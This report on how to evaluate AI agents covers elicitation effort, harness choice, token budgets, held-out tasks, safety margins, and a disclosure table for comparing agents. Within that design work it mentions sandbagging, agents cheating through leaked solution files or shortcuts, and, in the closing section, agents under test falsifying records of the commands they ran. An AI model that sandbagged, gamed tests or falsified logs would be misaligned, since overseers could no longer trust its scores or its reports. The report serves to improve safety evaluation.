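In its example protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause serious harm on their own, METR (2024) recommends very cautious thresholds for a first evaluation. Because such thresholds can cause false alarms, METR says a company whose model crosses one should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. METR also warns that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wants, and recommends that independent experts examine them.

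### What the guidance says about tools and harnesses

The main official documents treat the harness as something evaluators should improve before they trust a low score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to do this, including access to "a command line, a Python interpreter, or the internet", an "agent scaffold", and several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Its researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, look for "egregious failures" and report both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

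The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, has similar requirements. Companies that sign the code agree to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". At a minimum, their elicitation has to match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study and the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". A company that plans to put its model in a full coding product therefore can't rely on a low score from a much thinner harness.

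Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement is planned to start on August 2, 2026. Company policies were less consistent than the code. Of the twelve METR reviewed in December 2025, only seven committed to thorough elicitation. A METR template for companies with less advanced models includes trying several harnesses, which would have helped in the invented case.

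The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers "language models and AI agent systems", and its practices are voluntary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, took three test-design principles from the draft: comparability between models, similarity to real use, and control of costs.

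These principles can conflict, and the network's guide helps explain when each should take priority. Graders should apply the same criteria to every model, but how strictly evaluators standardise prompts and settings should depend on their goal, because they learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly. When the goal is to find a model's best performance, the network accepts unequal conditions. Its guide doesn't cover the problems specific to testing agents. For harness design, it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft and METR's 2024 protocol, which METR labelled version 0.1.

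### How much budget is enough

METR's protocol ties the budget to the length of the task. The agent should have computation worth at least "2x the cost of human labor needed to complete the task". If an expert who charges $100 an hour would need eight hours, the agent gets at least $1,600. At the same rate, a two-minute task would need only about $7. AISI's most expensive run under a limit of 50 million tokens cost $60 or less, far below the budget for the eight-hour task. Scaling the budget this way avoids the main fault of a fixed token limit, which cuts off the longest tasks first.

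The EU code calls for "adequate compute budgets" that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but doesn't specify a sum of money. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also covers engineers' time, so that evaluators can find software bugs and refusals that produce "artificially lowered capability estimates". Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

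A harness can also lower a score by making it obvious that the agent is being tested. The code calls on companies to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects an evaluation. The network warns that cues in the input can change a model's behaviour even if the model never mentions them. A sparse test harness may contain more such cues than the product people use, and raising the token limit would not remove them.

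### Cyber capabilities at different budgets

Evidence from 2026 shows that the compute budget can change a safety-relevant estimate a lot. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack and the other a 7-step attack. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

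If a model's score keeps rising with more tokens, the evaluator's token budget can determine whether the model falls above or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 38% with 10 million tokens and gains 8 points from every tenfold increase. It scores 46% with 100 million tokens and reaches 50% at about 316 million. An evaluator who stops at 100 million would correctly report a score below the threshold, but an attacker using four times as many tokens could get the model above it.

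*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, this time horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

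Some of that increase may be due to the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. But an attacker can often retry too, so the higher figure may still be the relevant one for safety.

The same study estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so this lag indicates how long defenders have to prepare. The change from the reruns was larger than the lag, so a comparison that gave reruns only to GLM-5 could have put it ahead.

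Other estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models depend on their own test conditions. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 cyber tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In internal tests in 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an overall AISI range of four to seven months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

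These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show that the budget changed the lag. A low limit may make the lag look shorter, since newer models gained the most from larger limits in AISI's other work. AISI also found that two leading closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all the longest tasks in its cyber suite even with 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks are too easy to measure how far ahead the two models are. But open models might also benefit from larger limits, and only a test of both groups at several budgets would show how the lag changes.

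Direct evidence on the harness is harder to find. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how test conditions affect measured safety, lists dangerous knowledge and cyberattack skills as topics for future research. It gives them the highest priority because a harness that misrepresents what a model knows about such subjects could have catastrophic consequences. For now, evaluators have to rely partly on evidence from ordinary tasks, which is mixed. METR's simple harnesses compared well with commercial ones, but the choice of harness greatly affected some models' results on GAIA.

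### Can an evaluator try too hard?

Critics of open-ended elicitation can point out that it has no natural end. Someone can always suggest another tool, another prompt or ten times as many tokens, so no negative result would ever be conclusive, however long a company spent testing.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high if evaluators tune the harness on the tasks they use for the final score. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Agents can also inflate the score by cheating, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. A more capable harness may make that easier, since an agent with a command line can search the disk. NIST advises evaluators to check transcripts for cheating, close such loopholes and standardise what agents may do. If 10 of the 57 successes in the invented case came from leaked solutions,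 excluding them would lower the score to 47% and put the model back below the threshold.

Even if the 57% is reported honestly, it may overstate what a realistic user could do. A specialist team with months to spare is a poor proxy for an amateur who downloads a chatbot. AISI therefore considers how much skill, expert knowledge and computing power different kinds of malicious actor have. The EU code's rule about matching misusers serves a similar purpose, but its appendix on elicitation doesn't specify how much time or money to assume. The code's rules on protecting models from theft do describe an attacker in detail, as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. With a similar description of misusers, evaluators would know how much effort to put into elicitation.

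This objection is weaker than it looks. A skilled engineer may need months to build a good harness, but once the code is public, an amateur can use it the same day. A fair estimate of what an amateur could do should therefore assume at least the best freely available harness. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the computing budget, since every user has to pay for tokens.

### Held-out tasks

Holding out some tasks addresses the worry about tuning. The network recommends that evaluators try out ideas on two to five items, tune their settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It also recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect. METR likewise improves its agents on one set of tasks and scores them on another. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder describes removing a model's "spurious failures"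 on the first set before running the second.

If the model in the invented case also scored 57% on tasks the engineers had never seen, tuning to particular tasks could not explain the result. But a small held-out set gives an imprecise estimate. The network's split would hold out 20 to 30 of 100 tasks. With 20 tasks and one run of each, the model would have to fail at least 15 before the evaluator could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 50%, so a score of 38% would not be low enough. METR's rule for such cases is to keep repeating the runs, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above the threshold. Repeats can't make up for having too few tasks, so an evaluator who wants to claim that a model is safe may have to write more tasks.

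### When to stop

METR's test for whether evaluators have done enough elicitation is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the model's performance on the held-out tasks. This is a sensible standard because it covers only improvements that are easy to find, not every harness anyone might build. But evaluators usually judge their own work. They could instead ask a second team to spend a week trying to beat the score. In the invented case, if a second team had reached 57% within that week, it would have shown that the first had stopped too soon.

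Reading the failed runs can reveal the same thing with less work. METR asks someone to read each run that fell short of the maximum score and check whether the task, the scoring or the harness was to blame. Suppose that in 25 of the model's 62 failures, the harness had deleted something the model needed or a tool had crashed. If half of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the score would be about 50% instead of 38%. The claim that the model was below the threshold would then be indefensible, even if nobody had built a better harness.

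Stating a limit on effort makes the remaining uncertainty easier to judge. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A result from such a team is weak evidence of what a government could achieve in two years, but readers can see which attackers it covers, which they couldn't do if the only reported finding were "We found no dangerous ability."

The evaluator can then add a safety margin for later improvements. METR adjusts the measured score for further elicitation before comparing it with a threshold, and its template for company policies includes "appropriate safety margins" (METR, 2025). In the invented case, a 10-point margin would raise the score from 38% to 48% and still give the wrong answer, while a 15-point margin would raise it to 53% and trigger the safeguards. A company that picks the margin after seeing the score can therefore choose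 the result it prefers. It would be better to set the margin beforehand, based on how much new harnesses and larger budgets have improved earlier models.

Small gains can matter more than they appear to when the threshold is a time horizon. METR's protocol groups tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as those in the level before. It adds up the average success rate at each level to get a total L, and converts this into a horizon in hours:

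H = 4ᴸ / 60

If a better harness raises the success rate by 10 points at each of five levels, L rises by 0.5 and the horizon H doubles, for example from 40 to 80 minutes. In 2024, METR considered it unlikely that a model with a horizon below one hour posed a substantial risk of catastrophe. That judgment would no longer have applied to this model after the modest improvement in its harness.

Companies also need safety margins when they compare two of their own models. Under the EU code, a new model can qualify for lighter checks if it scores no higher on a set of simple benchmarks than an older model already accepted as safe. The company must allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If its engineers developed the harness around the older model, the new one may score lower only because the harness suits it less well. Using the same harness for both would not prevent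 this error, and the company could skip the full assessment for a more capable model.

Any margin relies on a forecast of how much harnesses will improve, and a better harness than anyone expected may appear after the model's release. A company that hosts its own model can then repeat the tests and add safeguards. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every improvement that users might make for as long as the model remains useful, including further training. METR notes that a decision to release a model's weights has to account for this training, even though it happens after the company's tests.

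## A standard for comparing long-horizon agents

No official standard yet covers comparisons of agents whose scores depend on the harness. NIST calls the practices in its January 2026 draft preliminary. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science were still raising open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul in 2026.

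An evaluator can still build a defensible procedure from existing work, though nobody has tested the whole procedure. Some of the rules below are established practice: official guidance recommends them or major evaluators already follow them. Others come from a single named proposal. The rules described as new are a synthesis of the evidence on memory, budgets and repeated runs.

### Before the first run

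The evaluator first writes down the claim, the main comparison and the main budget, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result after seeing the scores. Stating the purpose in advance is established practice. The network asks for it before any run, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists the purpose first among five things to report. This standard is stricter because it also requires the evaluator to name the main comparison and budget in advance.

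Evaluators should choose a harness that fits the claim they are making, so that readers don't credit a model with its provider's engineering. They should use a common harness to compare models under equal conditions, and each provider's own harness to compare the models' best performance. If they want to make both claims, they should run both comparisons and report the results separately, as ARC Prize does. In the two-by-two grid that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the harnesses must differ in a way that is likely to affect behaviour, such as how they compress old context or report errors.

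OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also allows a fixed set of standard harnesses, if the evaluator chooses them in advance, and suggests Codex as a shared harness for coding. Codex is open source, but OpenAI develops it alongside its own models, so a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models should not rely on Codex alone. On ShellBench, two leading OpenAI models did unusually badly in Claude Code, and Anthropic's models could have the same problem in Codex.

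Next, the evaluator fixes and publishes the tools, observation format, memory policy, prompts and software versions. Otherwise, the effect of a software update between two tests can be mistaken for a difference between the models. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats scores as comparable only when the operating system, applications and harness packages have fixed, published versions. Zhang and colleagues also keep the task order, grading script and stopping rules constant. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of each run, because providers sometimes change which model a name refers to without notice.

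Under a new rule, the common harness should give every model some way to recover old information, unless the claim is about how models perform without one. Otherwise, a model might fail only because the harness deleted the sole record of a fact. Written summaries are one option, and they closed most of the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses in Lencevicius's tests of one model.

Tuning on separate tasks is an established way to prevent scores that reflect familiarity with the test. Giving each model equal tuning effort is new. It keeps evaluators from treating a harness as neutral when engineers have spent months fitting it to one model. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain had tuned for one model and that scored lower with another.

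Equal effort means the same number of tuning attempts and the same engineering hours for each model. In the common harness, the evaluator tries every change on all the models and keeps it only if the average score improves. In the provider harnesses, each model gets its own equal allowance. This equalises only the evaluator's work, not the work that providers have already put into their context features. The network advises recording every setting tried, including discarded ones, and readers can use that record to check how even the effort was.

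### During and after the runs

Publishing scores at several budgets shows whether the agents' ranking depends on the cutoff. AISI already publishes such curves. The standard proposed here adds fixing at least two budgets before testing. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI advises describing it as performance at that budget, not as the model's ceiling.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts at $4 each costs $20 per success, while one that succeeds in 50% of attempts at $12 each costs $24. The less reliable agent is better value if failures are harmless and easy to detect.

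Official guidance recommends repeated runs and uncertainty intervals, which prevent one lucky run from deciding a ranking. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the task-by-task difference between the models, as well as for each model's score.

Zhang and colleagues propose counting ranking reversals between harnesses, so that nobody presents a ranking from one harness as general. But half of the reversals in their grid depended on a half-point lead. A new and stricter rule is to call a reversal confirmed only if each model leads in one harness by more than chance can explain. The evaluator should also report how much the lead changes between harnesses, with an uncertainty interval, because a lead that shrinks from 20 points to 2 matters even if the order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend partial eta-squared to measure the interaction between model and harness,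 but they warn that a large value is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal.

Finally, the evaluator publishes the logs, failures and restarts, which prevents selective counting and exposes successes achieved by cheating. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. When they rescored saved outputs under different rules, scores changed by up to 20.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks on one tool-use benchmark.

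In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reporting only passes and failures threatens a test's credibility. Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude one harness from their leaderboard after automated log analysis revealed a data leak. OpenAI describes a METR test in which GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers discounted successes that exploited shortcuts.

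Under a new rule, the evaluator lists beforehand which errors justify a restart, applies that list to every model, and publishes a second score that counts every restarted attempt as a failure.

### A disclosure table

Several groups have designed forms for this information. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and records how each one changes. The table below combines ideas from this paper and other proposals, and its last column names proposals with a similar field.

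| Field | What to record | Similar field in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Purpose, main comparison, main budget, date of the decision | OpenAI; ISED |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, task list, grader version, scoring rule | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Masters and colleagues |
| Models | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting, dates of runs | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; OpenAI |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools, retry and stopping rules | Zhang and colleagues; Gertler and colleagues |
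| Observations | Text, images or both; anything the harness labels or leaves out | Masters and colleagues, within the run record |
| Memory | Context limit, truncation or compaction, notes, reasoning replay | Zhang and colleagues; Gertler and colleagues |
| Tuning | Tasks, attempts and hours per model; discarded settings | The network, in part |
| Budget | Limits and actual use of tokens, moves, time and money; prices and their date | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; OpenAI |
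| Runs | Attempts started, finished, failed, restarted and excluded, with reasons | Masters and colleagues, in part |
| Changes | Every change to the harness during a run, and who or what made it | Gertler and colleagues |
| Results | Score of each pair at each budget, intervals for differences, reversals | Zhang and colleagues, in part |
| Logs | Where they are, what is missing and why | Masters and colleagues |

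The Harness Card of Zhang and colleagues describes the configuration in the most detail, with seven layers that range from time limits to permissions. It doesn't include the number of failed attempts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form includes a count for each type of failure, but its harness field omits the memory policy.

Masters and colleagues want evaluators to publish the full record of each run, the rule used to score it, and a list of what that rule leaves out. This takes more storage and care than a one-page form, but later researchers can rescore the same runs without paying for new ones. For agents that edit their own tools or instructions, Gertler and colleagues would record the harness at release and at the start and end of each run, along with every important change in between. A separate template, HarnessCard, describes a harness only once, at publication.

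None of these forms has a field for tuning effort.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B is better at repairing large software projects. The evaluator has 150 unpublished tasks and uses 50 for tuning and 100 for the test. The network suggests using a larger share for tuning, but adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage.

Both models run in a small public harness that summarises old steps, and each also runs in its provider's harness. The limits are 2 million and 8 million tokens per attempt, and the evaluator names 8 million as the main budget before the runs start. The harnesses don't show the models the limit, so the evaluator can take the 2-million-token scores from the 8-million-token runs, as AISI does.

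Each of the four model-harness pairs gets four passes over the tuning tasks, or 800 attempts in total. Each pair then runs the test three times, for another 1,200 attempts. If an average attempt costs $4, tuning costs $3,200 and the test $4,800. The total is $8,000, plus the engineers' pay.

| Tokens per attempt | Harness | A solves | B solves | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
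| 2 million | Common | 41% | 40% | 1 | −6 to 8 |
| 2 million | Provider | 52% | 57% | −5 | −12 to 2 |
| 8 million | Common | 58% | 49% | 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 8 million | Provider | 66% | 68% | −2 | −9 to 5 |

To calculate the intervals, the evaluator subtracts B's success rate from A's on each task. If A solves a task in all three runs and B solves it in one, the difference is 0.67. Suppose the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 0.35 in every row. The standard error of the lead is then 0.35 / √100 = 0.035, or 3.5 points, and the interval extends about 7 points either way.

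At 8 million tokens, A leads in the common harness and B in the provider harnesses. B's 2-point lead could easily be chance, so the evaluator can't call this a confirmed reversal. But A's lead is 11 points larger in the common harness. If the task-by-task changes in the lead have a standard deviation of 0.45, the interval for that figure is 2 to 20 points, so the choice of harness does affect the comparison. The results justify this sentence:

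> Models A and B attempted 100 unpublished software-repair tasks, with up to 8 million tokens per attempt. In the common harness, A's solve rate was 9 percentage points higher than B's (95% interval 2 to 16). When each model ran in its own provider's harness, neither had a clear lead (the difference, A minus B, was −2 points, with a 95% interval of −9 to 5).

They don't justify saying that A is the better model. A company that plans to use the providers' harnesses would have no reason to prefer A, and at 2 million tokens no model clearly leads in either condition.

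### When only one harness is affordable

An evaluator with less money can take an existing public harness, such as mini-SWE-agent for coding, and use it unchanged. This removes the tuning cost, apart from a few attempts to find bugs. With 10 trial attempts per model and three runs of the same 100 tasks, the comparison takes 620 attempts and costs about $2,480, less than a third of the full design. If the common-harness results came out the same, they would support a weaker claim:

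> Model A's solve rate on these tasks was 9 percentage points higher than model B's (95% interval 2 to 16) in this version of this harness, with up to 8 million tokens per attempt. The ranking may differ in other harnesses.

If the evaluator also drops the repeat runs, a 9-point lead could become inconclusive. In the example, the task-by-task differences have a variance of 0.35², or 0.1225. Suppose 0.067 of that comes from chance variation between runs. With one run instead of three, that part triples, the total variance rises to about 0.256, and the interval extends about 10 points either way.

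Adding tasks is a better use of the budget than repeating them if the evaluator has more tasks available and the claim isn't about reliability. Running 300 tasks once costs the same as running 100 tasks three times, and the interval shrinks to just under 6 points either way.

For another $600, the evaluator could run both models three times on 25 randomly chosen tasks in a second harness. This would reveal a serious incompatibility, such as a model whose replies the first harness can't parse. It would miss most moderate interactions between model and harness, because the interval for the change in the lead between harnesses would extend about 18 points either way.

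### Cost

The full design costs far more than $8,000 when the games are long. At the prices ARC Prize paid for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, running the model once in each harness costs about $43,400, so doing this three times for each of two such models would cost about $260,000. If only the richest laboratories could afford to follow the standard, independent evaluators would lose influence over which models people trust.

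The easiest rules, however, take very little work. Writing down the claim takes an hour. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added automatic disclosure to two open-source harnesses with about 30 lines of code each. Running a second harness can also cost less than running the first. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the GPT-5.4 runs cost $34 in the minimal harness and $22 in the improved one.

Evaluators who can't afford every step of this standard should make a weaker claim that fits their evidence. They should drop the second harness before they stop reporting failures, because readers can allow for a missing harness but can't allow for failures they were never told about. This report leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

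### Trade secrets

Companies may refuse to publish prompts or compaction methods that took years to develop. OpenAI's own list of recommended disclosures is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". ISED's exceptions are narrower. It accepts withholding details where publication could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of the evaluation, but does not list protecting a commercial advantage as a reason.

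The common harness avoids this problem if every part of it is public. For provider harnesses, Gertler and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of each secret file and letting authorised auditors inspect the original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes the code. Readers could compare hashes to check that two tests used the same prompt, without seeing the prompt itself.

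Readers can't tell from a hash of the prompt whether it contains advice about the benchmark, and most will never have an auditor's access. A score from a harness with secret parts can still support a claim about the product that customers buy, but it is weaker evidence about the model. The published claim should name the secret parts.

Full logs can also reveal hidden tasks or working cyberattacks. Masters and colleagues would let evaluators remove or restrict such material, as long as they list what is missing and explain why.

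### Harnesses that go out of date

A benchmark may stay in use for years, while developers change their harnesses every few weeks. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that assumptions built into a harness become outdated as models improve. For example, an old common harness might keep reminding a model to check its work after the reminders have become a distraction. But if the evaluator updates the harness, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones.

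METR faced this problem when it expanded its tasks and moved to different testing software. According to OpenAI, METR announced the change and retested models in the new setup. Retesting every model can be expensive, and providers withdraw old models. A cheaper rule, also new, is to run a few older models in both versions of the harness. If the update raises all their scores by about 4 points, the old ranking is probably still usable. If it raises one model's score by 4 points and another's by 12, no single correction can convert the old scores, and the evaluator should keep the old and new scores in separate tables.

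Some agents edit their harness during a run, so Gertler and colleagues propose storing the list of changes where the agent can't alter it and checking it against independent observations. They cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents under test had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such falsified entries, all minor.
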